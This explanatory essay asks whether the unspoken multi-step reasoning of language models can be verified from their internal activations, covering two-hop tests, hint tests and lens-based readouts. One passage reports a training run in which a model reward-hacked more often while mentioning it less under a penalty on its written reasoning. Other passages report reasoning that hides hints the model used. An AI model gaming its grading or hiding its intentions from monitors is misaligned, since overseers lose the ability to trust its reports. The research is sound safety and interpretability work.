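# Whether the unspoken reasoning of language models can be verified from their internal activations

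## What is latent multi-step reasoning, and what would count as verifying it?

A language model does latent multi-step reasoning when it computes an answer through intermediate results that it never writes out. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can reply "Austin" without first writing "Texas". Most people would have to think of Texas to answer, but it is hard to tell from the model's one-word reply whether it computed anything corresponding to Texas.

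However, researchers can record the numbers inside the network, and can also change them while the model runs to see what happens to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output, uses both methods. The question is whether they can confirm that the unspoken steps took place and produced the answer.

### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a series of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To produce longer text, the model selects a token using these probabilities,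 appends it to the input and runs again.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, for instance from the word "Dallas" to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

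Neither part overwrites the vector it reads. It adds its result, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at layer ℓ is

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

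A model's activations are the numbers it computes during a forward pass. Researchers mostly look for unspoken steps in the residual stream, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains why in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, using the example (3 + 4) × 2. The natural way to compute this is to get seven first, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. One layer therefore has to write seven to the residual stream, the only place to store it between layers, and a later layer has to read it. Texas would also have to be stored there, if the model uses it at all.

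### Why depth limits the number of steps

Each layer can use only what earlier layers wrote, so information travels at most L steps within one forward pass of a model with L layers (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). If the only layer able to turn "Texas" into "Austin" comes before the layer that works out "Texas", the model can't complete the second step in that pass. To carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom, it has to output a token and read it in on the next pass.

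*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves one version of this limit for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. In a single pass, these transformers can solve only problems that fixed-depth logic circuits can solve, which excludes even checking whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can.

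A theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses as motivation, states a condition in numbers. A model with L layers fails at applying L functions one after another whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (the units that do the moving of information) in each layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number, and n the length of the input. It takes an absurdly long input to meet this condition. For a two-layer model with 16 heads of size 64 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 16,384, and n would have to reach 2 to the power 3,584. The theorem establishes that the limit exists; it won't predict a failure on any question a user could type.

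Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a more practical measure for real models, the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can carry out between one human-readable point and the next. For four of Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits ranging from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These figures don't translate into thousands of reasoning steps, because an elementary operation is far smaller than a step of reasoning (adding up four numbers already takes two in sequence). Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, name depth as the main bottleneck for unwritten reasoning and report that some tasks need a minimum number of layers. Large models still appear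 to have room for the two steps in the Texas example, but researchers have to test whether a particular model takes them on a particular question.

### Two-hop questions and shortcuts

The Dallas question is a two-hop question because answering it by reasoning requires finding a fact it does not state and then using that fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, write the two hops as functions. The first maps the head entity to a bridge entity, r₁(e₁) = e₂, and the second maps the bridge entity to the answer, r₂(e₂) = e₃. Here e₁ is Dallas, r₁ is "the state containing", e₂ is Texas, r₂ is "the capital of" and e₃ is Austin. "Intermediate" is a broader term for e₂ that also covers the seven in the sum above.

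A shortcut is any route from question to answer that does not use the intermediate. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a subject-object shortcut, the head entity and the answer appear together so often in the training text that the model associates them directly. Many documents mention both Dallas and Austin, for example. In a relation-object shortcut, the wording of the relation is enough to suggest the answer. A phrase like "the capital of the state" might make Austin a likely guess whatever city follows. A sign of either shortcut is that the model can answer correctly from only part of the question.

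A model can use a shortcut and genuine steps in the same pass, because layers add their results together and both routes can push towards the same word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that made the Dallas question familiar, reports finding both at once. Asking whether a model reasoned or remembered may therefore not have a single answer.

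### Three places where reasoning can happen

Lindsey and colleagues use "in its head" to describe reasoning that a model does within the forward pass. A model can also write out its steps before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each written token carries information into the next pass, and anyone can read it. Some experimental systems, called latent reasoning models, pass a vector from one step to the next instead of a word.

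"Latent" reasoning can mean reasoning within a single forward pass or reasoning that passes vectors from one step to the next, and the two differ considerably in how much they can hide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how the hidden depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T and the vector size D. For an ordinary transformer, it grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), however long the chain of thought, because every printed token counts as a readable point. For a model that passes vectors, this depth is multiplied by the number of steps, assuming nobody can read the vectors.

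In practice these places overlap. A model that writes a chain of thought still performs a full forward pass for every token, and each pass can include unspoken reasoning. The pass that produces the answer can draw on either the original question or the written steps.

### Two meanings of faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful when the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a case where the prompt influences the answer through the written steps instead of bypassing them. One check is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) collects mixed findings. Models frequently follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and some keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but written reasoning tends to be faithful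 when a model needs it to do the task.

A researcher's account of a model's internals is mechanistically faithful if it matches what the model computes. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, by the Anthropic researcher Olah (2025), raises the problem of faithfulness for stand-ins that researchers train to imitate parts of a model with more readable components. Just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, a stand-in with the right outputs may still work differently inside. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes this happening with cross-layer transcoders, which are stand-ins for a model's MLP layers. In a toy model whose true workings were known, the transcoders could match the model's behaviour while recasting a deep multi-hop computation as a sum of shallow single-hop ones, so anyone relying on them would have missed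 the intermediate steps.

Both meanings come from a more general one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. They advise against using human opinion to judge faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also advise against judging it by correct answers, because an explanation should work for the model's mistakes too.

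Correctness is separate from the other properties. A model might place Dallas in Texas and then recall Houston as the capital, reaching a wrong answer through two real steps. Or it might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" when the answer came from a memorised pairing of Dallas and Austin, in which case the written reasoning is true but unfaithful. A researcher could misdescribe the model's internals in either case.

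### Five claims, from weak to strong

Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never turn up, and recommend asking how faithful an explanation is. Verification also comes in degrees. The statement "the model worked out Texas and used it" can stand for any of five claims:

1. The answer is right.
2. Researchers can read the intermediate from the activations.
3. Changing the intermediate changes the answer as predicted.
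4. The route through the intermediate carries most of the effect.
5. The account holds across prompts.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The bottom rung is correlations, the middle rung is the effects of interventions, and the top rung is counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. In a pilot study, they compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them and found that readers could interpret roughly half as going beyond the evidence. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments.

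Checking whether an answer is right requires only the output and an answer key. A correct answer could still have come from any of the shortcuts above, though carefully chosen questions can make shortcuts less likely.

Reading the intermediate requires a readout, a method that translates activations into words or labels, and evidence that it works on examples that weren't used to build it. A successful reading is correlational evidence, and it is weaker than it looks because a model may retrieve facts it doesn't need. Nanda points out that when a model processes the name Michael Jordan, it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else before anything in the text makes them relevant. Similarly, "Texas" may well be readable at the word "Dallas" in a question about the city's weather. Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence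 can contain enough information to single out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

To test the claim that changing the intermediate changes the answer, researchers have to intervene. In patching, they replace part of an activation during the forward pass and let the rest of the computation run. They should predict a specific result beforehand, such as that the model will say Sacramento when California replaces Texas. A merely different answer proves little, because crude damage to a network also changes its answers. Šekrst and Geld value this kind of test because it is independent of the explanation, since a wrong explanation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

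A swap can succeed even if the model did not reason in two steps. Nanda's example is a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model's vectors for France and Paris might share a general "Frenchness", so swapping France for another country would partly swap the answer too. To check for this, researchers can swap the answer directly in the same layers and compare the results. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer in the layers that mattered, which counts against this explanation. When Nanda's team repeated the exercise on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, swapping the answer worked better. He suspects that the questions were too easy to distinguish the two explanations.

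Whether the intermediate route carries most of the effect is a question of amounts. Barez and colleagues give two scores for a set of components S, where M is average performance, say the probability of the right answer:

necessity = 1 − M(S removed) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything except S removed) / M(intact model)

"Removed" means that researchers replace the activations with neutral reference values, a procedure called ablation. In a made-up example, if removing the Texas components cut the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.2, necessity would be 0.75. Researchers need both scores because a two-step route and a memorised shortcut might each be able to produce "Austin" alone. Both routes would then score high on sufficiency and close to zero on necessity, and a researcher who tested only for sufficiency could declare either one the mechanism. Barez and colleagues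 also want a comparison with random components of the same size, and admit that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary.

To hold across prompts, an account must also work for other cities, relations and wordings. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which the intervention has at least some minimum effect, and a consistency score that equals 1 when the effect is identical for every paraphrase of a question. Researchers should test the account on prompts they didn't use to develop it, and report the failures. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits, the sets of components that researchers think produce a behaviour, that looked right on the test set but failed when the inputs changed.

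## How much can outputs alone reveal?

Behavioural tests use only a model's input and output text. Anyone who can send a model questions can run them, which matters because outsiders usually can't record the activations of commercial models. A single correct answer supports only the weakest of the five claims above. Researchers can learn much more by choosing questions on which shortcuts fail, or by changing the prompt and checking how this affects the answer and the written reasoning.

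### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues use questions like "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A model that answers "the United States" may have found the year, 1984, and then the host of that year's Games. It may instead have connected an American actress with America, or guessed a country that has hosted the Olympics several times.

Their test, published in the ACL conference's *Findings* in 2025, removes such questions in stages. They check that the model can answer both single-hop questions, because a model that doesn't know Johansson's year of birth could fail the two-hop question without being bad at reasoning. They exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. They also remove cases where the model could guess the answer or get it from part of the question. The score, latent composability,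 is then

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly without written steps / two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts

The best models scored about 80% when the intermediate answer was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models knew both facts in each case. Averaging over all the questions would have hidden the gap. Models also did much better when they could write out the steps.

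There is more reason to doubt the 80% figure than the 5%. A person's name can suggest a country's capital or anthem even if the model never identifies the country, but names give much weaker clues about years. The check on training text is also imperfect because, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) notes, filtering documents on that scale is notoriously difficult.

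### Testing models on invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by making up the facts. Each set of facts linked a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers finetuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 of these sets, using 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 sets, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, to teach the models to combine the facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers tested whether the models could combine them without help.

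All four models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible cause of the total failure was that the layers held the two facts in the wrong order. But training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones made almost no difference. Wrong ordering was a poor explanation anyway, because about half the pairs should have been in the right order by chance. Training one of the layers to represent the intermediate answer didn't help with new questions either.

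Models did manage some silent two-hop reasoning when only the first fact was invented, so the earlier failure doesn't show that they can't do it. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. The second fact, who created Scala, had to come from the model's earlier training. Over 17 datasets of this kind, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first. Since it was unlikely to answer correctly without recalling the real fact, the highest score it could expect was about 65%, and it reached a little under a third of that.

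No document in the original training text could have connected Nadia with Scala's creator, so the model can't have memorised the answer. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. That conclusion depends on the invented names containing no clues to the answers. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, and one of their example facts is a birth in Finland. But a surname is little help in guessing someone's favourite programming language.

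Models also had some success with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence, because training on Russ and Showing together can teach a model to connect them directly. Models succeeded as well when the prompt contained the facts, mixed in with facts about ten other sets of people. In that case they only had to combine the facts, not retrieve them from memory.

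Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. They suspect that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer in a form it can't use to look up another fact, but this wouldn't explain why models can answer the mixed questions. They advise being as wary of failures as of successes, since an artificial experiment can make a model look less capable than it is.

### How many steps models manage without writing

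In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) returned to real facts but combined them in ways that few people would have written down. One question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The intermediate answer is 86, and the final answer is radon. He designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. He also avoided stock phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so a model might not need a separate step to find him.

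Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

The Gemini and Opus scores come from runs in which Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question. These filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but they give a model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Scores also depended on the choice of facts. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini's fell slightly.

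Opus 4.5 did far better when Greenblatt gave it tables listing the possible facts for each hop and repeated the problem and the tables in the prompt. It answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in recalling one fact after another, and less in following a chain. But reading from a table involves matching text, so the comparison doesn't isolate recall completely.

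Even making sure that a model isn't writing out its reasoning can be difficult. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its reply and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. He acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes wrote out reasoning that the service he used didn't return to him, which would make the scores too high.

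*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports newer results from models with published weights. One question asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. On questions like this, DeepSeek V3 scored 61% without filler and 70% with it, and Kimi K2 scored 69% and 75%. These scores aren't comparable with Greenblatt's, because a single letter is easier to guess than a Nobel laureate. On small systems of equations, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2.5 was trained to reason in writing, but with that reasoning suppressed, filler raised its score on the same task from 31% to 46%.

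All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, though Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, on Greenblatt's multi-hop questions.

### Planting a hint

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can test whether the text leaves out something that affected the answer. In a hint test, they ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when the hint is included, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Because models generate text partly at random, their answers sometimes change even without a hint, and a fair test has to allow for that.

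Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran such tests on models trained to reason in writing. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the rate at which the models revealed the hints they had used was often below 20%, although it was much higher in some settings. In earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, where the clue was a bias in the worked examples that preceded the question, the models also wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the clue.

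Hint tests are stronger evidence than a comparison of answers with explanations, because researchers change one thing and observe its effect. If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. A mention of the hint proves much less, because the model might have repeated it from the prompt and worked out the answer by itself. Hint tests also don't show how a model reaches an answer when the prompt contains no hint. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, needed evidence from inside a model to find that it wrote out a cosine calculation it showed no internal sign of performing.

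### Cutting the reasoning short

A truncation test measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs. Researchers let the model write out a full solution, then cut the text off partway and make it answer at once. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* on three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested the models on 250 grade-school maths problems and harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), all in 11 languages.

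A correct early answer means little if the model has already written it down, so the researchers count those cases separately. Let r be the fraction of the reasoning that they keep, a(r) the share of problems the model then gets right, and g(r) the share of those correct cases in which the answer already appears in the text. Their score is

latent reasoning score = average over r of a(r) × (1 − g(r))

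The product is the share of all problems that the model gets right before the answer appears in its own text, so a model that could only copy the answer from that text would score zero.

In English, the largest model scored 0.53 on the grade-school problems but only 0.06 on the AIME problems. Scores also varied by language, and the score for the grade-school problems in Swahili was 0.30. In several languages, models got about a fifth of the problems right with none of the reasoning.

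Liu and colleagues conclude that written steps mainly reveal an answer the model has already computed, but their test doesn't fully support this. The test cuts the text off and demands an answer, and the model may compute that answer only then. The text before the cut may also contain most of the work. If a model has written that three boxes of four eggs make twelve, and the question asks for the number of eggs in two such sets, the answer is absent but only one easy step is left. The model may also have memorised the answers to well-known problems. Liu and colleagues did find some memorisation, though they don't think it explains everything.

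The low AIME scores are also evidence against the general conclusion. On hard problems, these models rarely have a correct answer before they write it, which is consistent with the idea that they need the written steps.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

Training can change what a model writes about its reasoning without improving its behaviour. A model is reward hacking when it exploits the way its work is graded, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Penalising the model for discussing its hacking might teach it to stop hacking, or only to stop mentioning it. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which strong pressure of this kind led a model to hide its intentions.

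*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied such a penalty. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

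Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased by about a quarter. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this is one small run, and earlier findings on whether training makes written reasoning less informative are inconsistent, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*.

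Google could detect the unmentioned hacks from outputs because the hacks left signs in the solutions, which could be compared with the model's written reasoning. But the answer "Austin" alone doesn't show whether the model used Texas to find it.

### When different mechanisms give the same answers

Imagine a test of 100 questions, each asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city. A two-step model has one table that matches cities to states and another that matches states to capitals. Asked about Dallas, it finds Texas in the first table and then Austin in the second. A lookup model has the same two tables for single-fact questions, but it answers questions like those in the test using only a third table, which matches each of the 100 cities directly to a capital.

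Both models answer all 100 questions correctly, and both can correctly name the state Dallas is in and the capital of Texas. Ordinary training wouldn't necessarily favour the two-step model because, as Balesni and colleagues note, the standard training objective rewards the right answer however the model produced it. Timing the models wouldn't distinguish them either, because an ordinary transformer runs all its layers for every token, whichever method it uses.

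An invented town can separate the two. If researchers teach both models that the town is in Texas and ask for the capital of its state, the two-step model says "Austin" and the lookup model has no entry to use. But they may be dealing with a third model, which uses the direct pairs when it has them and takes two steps when it doesn't:

| Question | Two-step model | Lookup model | Lookup model with two steps as a fallback |
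|---|---|---|---|
| Which state is Dallas in? | Texas | Texas | Texas |
| What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| What is the capital of the state containing the invented town? | Austin | No entry | Austin |

The two-step model and the fallback model now give the same answer to every question in the enlarged test, although only the two-step model uses Texas when it answers the question about Dallas. Researchers could then state in the prompt that Texas has moved its capital to Houston. The fallback model would still answer "Austin" for Dallas, unless it also switched to two steps whenever the prompt changed a fact. Each extra test rules out some possible mechanisms, but others would always pass.

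The fallback model is a simplification, but real models seem to have both kinds of route, as Lindsey and colleagues report for the Dallas question. Llama's success with the invented Nadia therefore shows that it can combine two facts silently, but not that it does so when asked about Dallas.

### What a good behavioural test can rule out

A well-designed test can still rule out many explanations without access to a model's internals. If a model answers questions about Nadia's favourite language well above chance, memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. The model needs to know both that her favourite language is Scala and the relevant fact about Scala, so it must have used both. This conclusion applies to the model's performance over the whole set of questions, whatever the mechanism. It doesn't establish that the model formed a distinct representation of Scala along the way.

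Hint tests can prove that a piece of written reasoning is incomplete. Researchers only need to show that something in the prompt affected the answer and that the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Failures are harder to interpret. If a model knows both facts but scores at chance, it can't reliably combine them under those conditions, but a different prompt may bring the ability out. Adding a list of numbers nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop score, so a test without the list would have underestimated the model. Showing that a model must write out its reasoning to do something dangerous would therefore require trying many such prompts.

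For that purpose, Balesni and colleagues suggest moving beyond trivia questions. Researchers could have models attempt realistic harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning, and measure how often the monitor catches them. This would test the safeguard directly without requiring anyone to know how the model computes its answers.

Researchers can also check internal methods against behavioural results. If the models in Yang and colleagues' test find the country and usually fail to find the year, a good readout should detect the intermediate answer more often in the country questions than in the year questions.

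## How are intermediate steps read out of activations?

A readout translates activations into words. The simplest readouts reuse the step that produces the model's own predictions. Others need training, and some use a second language model to describe the activation in sentences. A powerful readout may compute an intermediate step itself and mislead researchers into thinking that the model being studied computed it.

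### The logit lens

To make a prediction, the model rescales the final residual stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, which has one row for each token. This gives every token a score, which the softmax function converts into a probability. The logit lens does the same to the residual stream h from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

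logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

If "Texas" ranks near the top halfway through the model, the activation there probably represents Texas, even though the model then outputs "Austin".

The logit lens takes little compute and needs no training, but it assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same way. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to add anything, but less reasonable in earlier layers. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier research found that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

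*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that Nanda reviewed, tests the logit lens on a question whose intermediate step is Mars and whose answer is "red". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens found both words in the upper layers. In the first 58% of the model's layers, it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea", although another lens found relevant words there.

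### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. It multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a vector b before the unembedding:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Researchers train A and b so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore predicts the output well from early layers but is bad at showing the intermediate steps. On the Mars question, training favours a lens that gives "red" over one that gives "Mars", because "red" is the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and that "Mars" appeared lower in the ranking in some layers.

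The tuned lens may only have detected that the question was about a colour and supplied a likely one. Someone relying on it might then conclude that the model went straight to the answer, even if it did not. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from its bias term b, which is the same for every input.

### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from an activation. To look for Texas in a model's activations, researchers could record activations from many questions about cities, label each one with the city's state, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the most common kind, scores each label with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.

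Gurnee and colleagues also use a simpler way to construct a direction that stands for an intermediate, such as China. They average the activations from several prompts that hint at China in different ways, then subtract the average for all the intermediates. The resulting direction doesn't depend on any one wording.

Probes can detect concepts that have no one-word name, but only those that researchers thought to label. They can also learn to do the task themselves. If the same cities appear in training and testing, a probe can memorise that Dallas is in Texas. It will then output Texas for any activation in which it can detect Dallas, whether or not the model has computed the state.

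Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, measure this. Researchers give every city a random label, keep the label fixed wherever the city appears, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The comparison gives a score:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

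A hypothetical probe that scores 95% on states and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its 95% score is poor evidence about the model. Testing the probe on cities outside its training data is another safeguard.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Like the tuned lens, it corrects for differences between layers, but it derives the correction from cause and effect inside the model instead of from training on the output.

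Suppose researchers add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and later ones. For a small enough δ, the shift at position t′ is approximately

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The part in square brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final vector changes when the j-th number in the earlier vector changes. Gurnee and colleagues calculate Jacobians for 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and average them over the passages and over all pairs of positions with t′ at or after t:

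J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by that matrix and apply the unembedding as usual:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ)h))

Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens again.

The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what an activation represents with how the model is using it at the time. For example, in the paper's prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the representation of a spider should make the model more likely to say "8". In a passage about gardens or horror films, the same change would favour other words. In all these cases, though, the model probably also becomes more likely to say "spider" at some point. Averaging keeps this common effect and weakens those that occur in only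 a few contexts.

In a toy example without rescaling, the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words. In the final layer, the first number is the score for "Texas" and the second is the score for "Austin", so W_U leaves them unchanged. In a middle layer, the second number represents Texas and the first has no effect on either word. On the Dallas question, the activation in this middle layer is h = (1, 2).

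The researchers average over three prompts. Raising the second number by one unit has these effects:

| Prompt | Change in "Texas" score | Change in "Austin" score |
|---|---|---|
| Question about state capitals | 0 | 3 |
| News story that names the state | 3 | 0 |
| Letter that names the state | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The J-lens scores are therefore

Texas: (0 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 4

Austin: (0 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 2

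and softmax turns these into 88% for "Texas" and 12% for "Austin". The logit lens would use the scores 1 and 2 directly and give "Austin" 73%, because it assumes that the numbers mean the same in both layers. A Jacobian from the capitals question alone would give scores of 0 and 6, and "Austin" would get more than 99%.

The result depends on the choice of prompts. If two of the three had been about capitals, "Austin" would have come first. "Austin" also gets some probability because representing Texas tends to make the word more likely, so a word in a readout may reflect only an association. The choice of prompts seems to matter less with real text. Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens built from only ten passages beat the other two lenses, and that restricting the kind of text did not meaningfully improve it.

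Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse what the average Jacobian approximates. Let f(h) be the average final-layer vector, over the current and later positions, that follows from an activation h. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal

Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. This is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h, so the J-lens would show what a linear model expects the rest of the text to contain. Real activations aren't Gaussian and real layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the errors from both causes were larger in layers further from the output.

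Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known one-word intermediate that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked the intermediates highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was large for arithmetic with several operations and for questions in other languages, but modest for two-hop questions. The logit lens, which is older and simpler, should therefore work nearly as well for finding an intermediate like Texas, at least in the later layers.

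### The J-space

The J-lens provides a direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of enough of these directions could reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that a few J-lens directions can form without negative weights:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

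Each v is a J-lens direction, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the closest vector of this form.

They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, that was typically about the point where another direction improved the fit no more than a random one would. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space as holding a few dozen concepts, but according to the paper, several directions may together represent one concept. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the top 25 of the readout at any comma, counting all the middle layers, and only one or two were in the top 25 in a single layer.

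The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside it, including much of the information for keeping track of grammar.

The same list experiment shows that a word in the readout can be only loosely related to the text. After Sonnet had read only the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". If the question had been about whales, a researcher could easily have mistaken "whale" for a step of reasoning.

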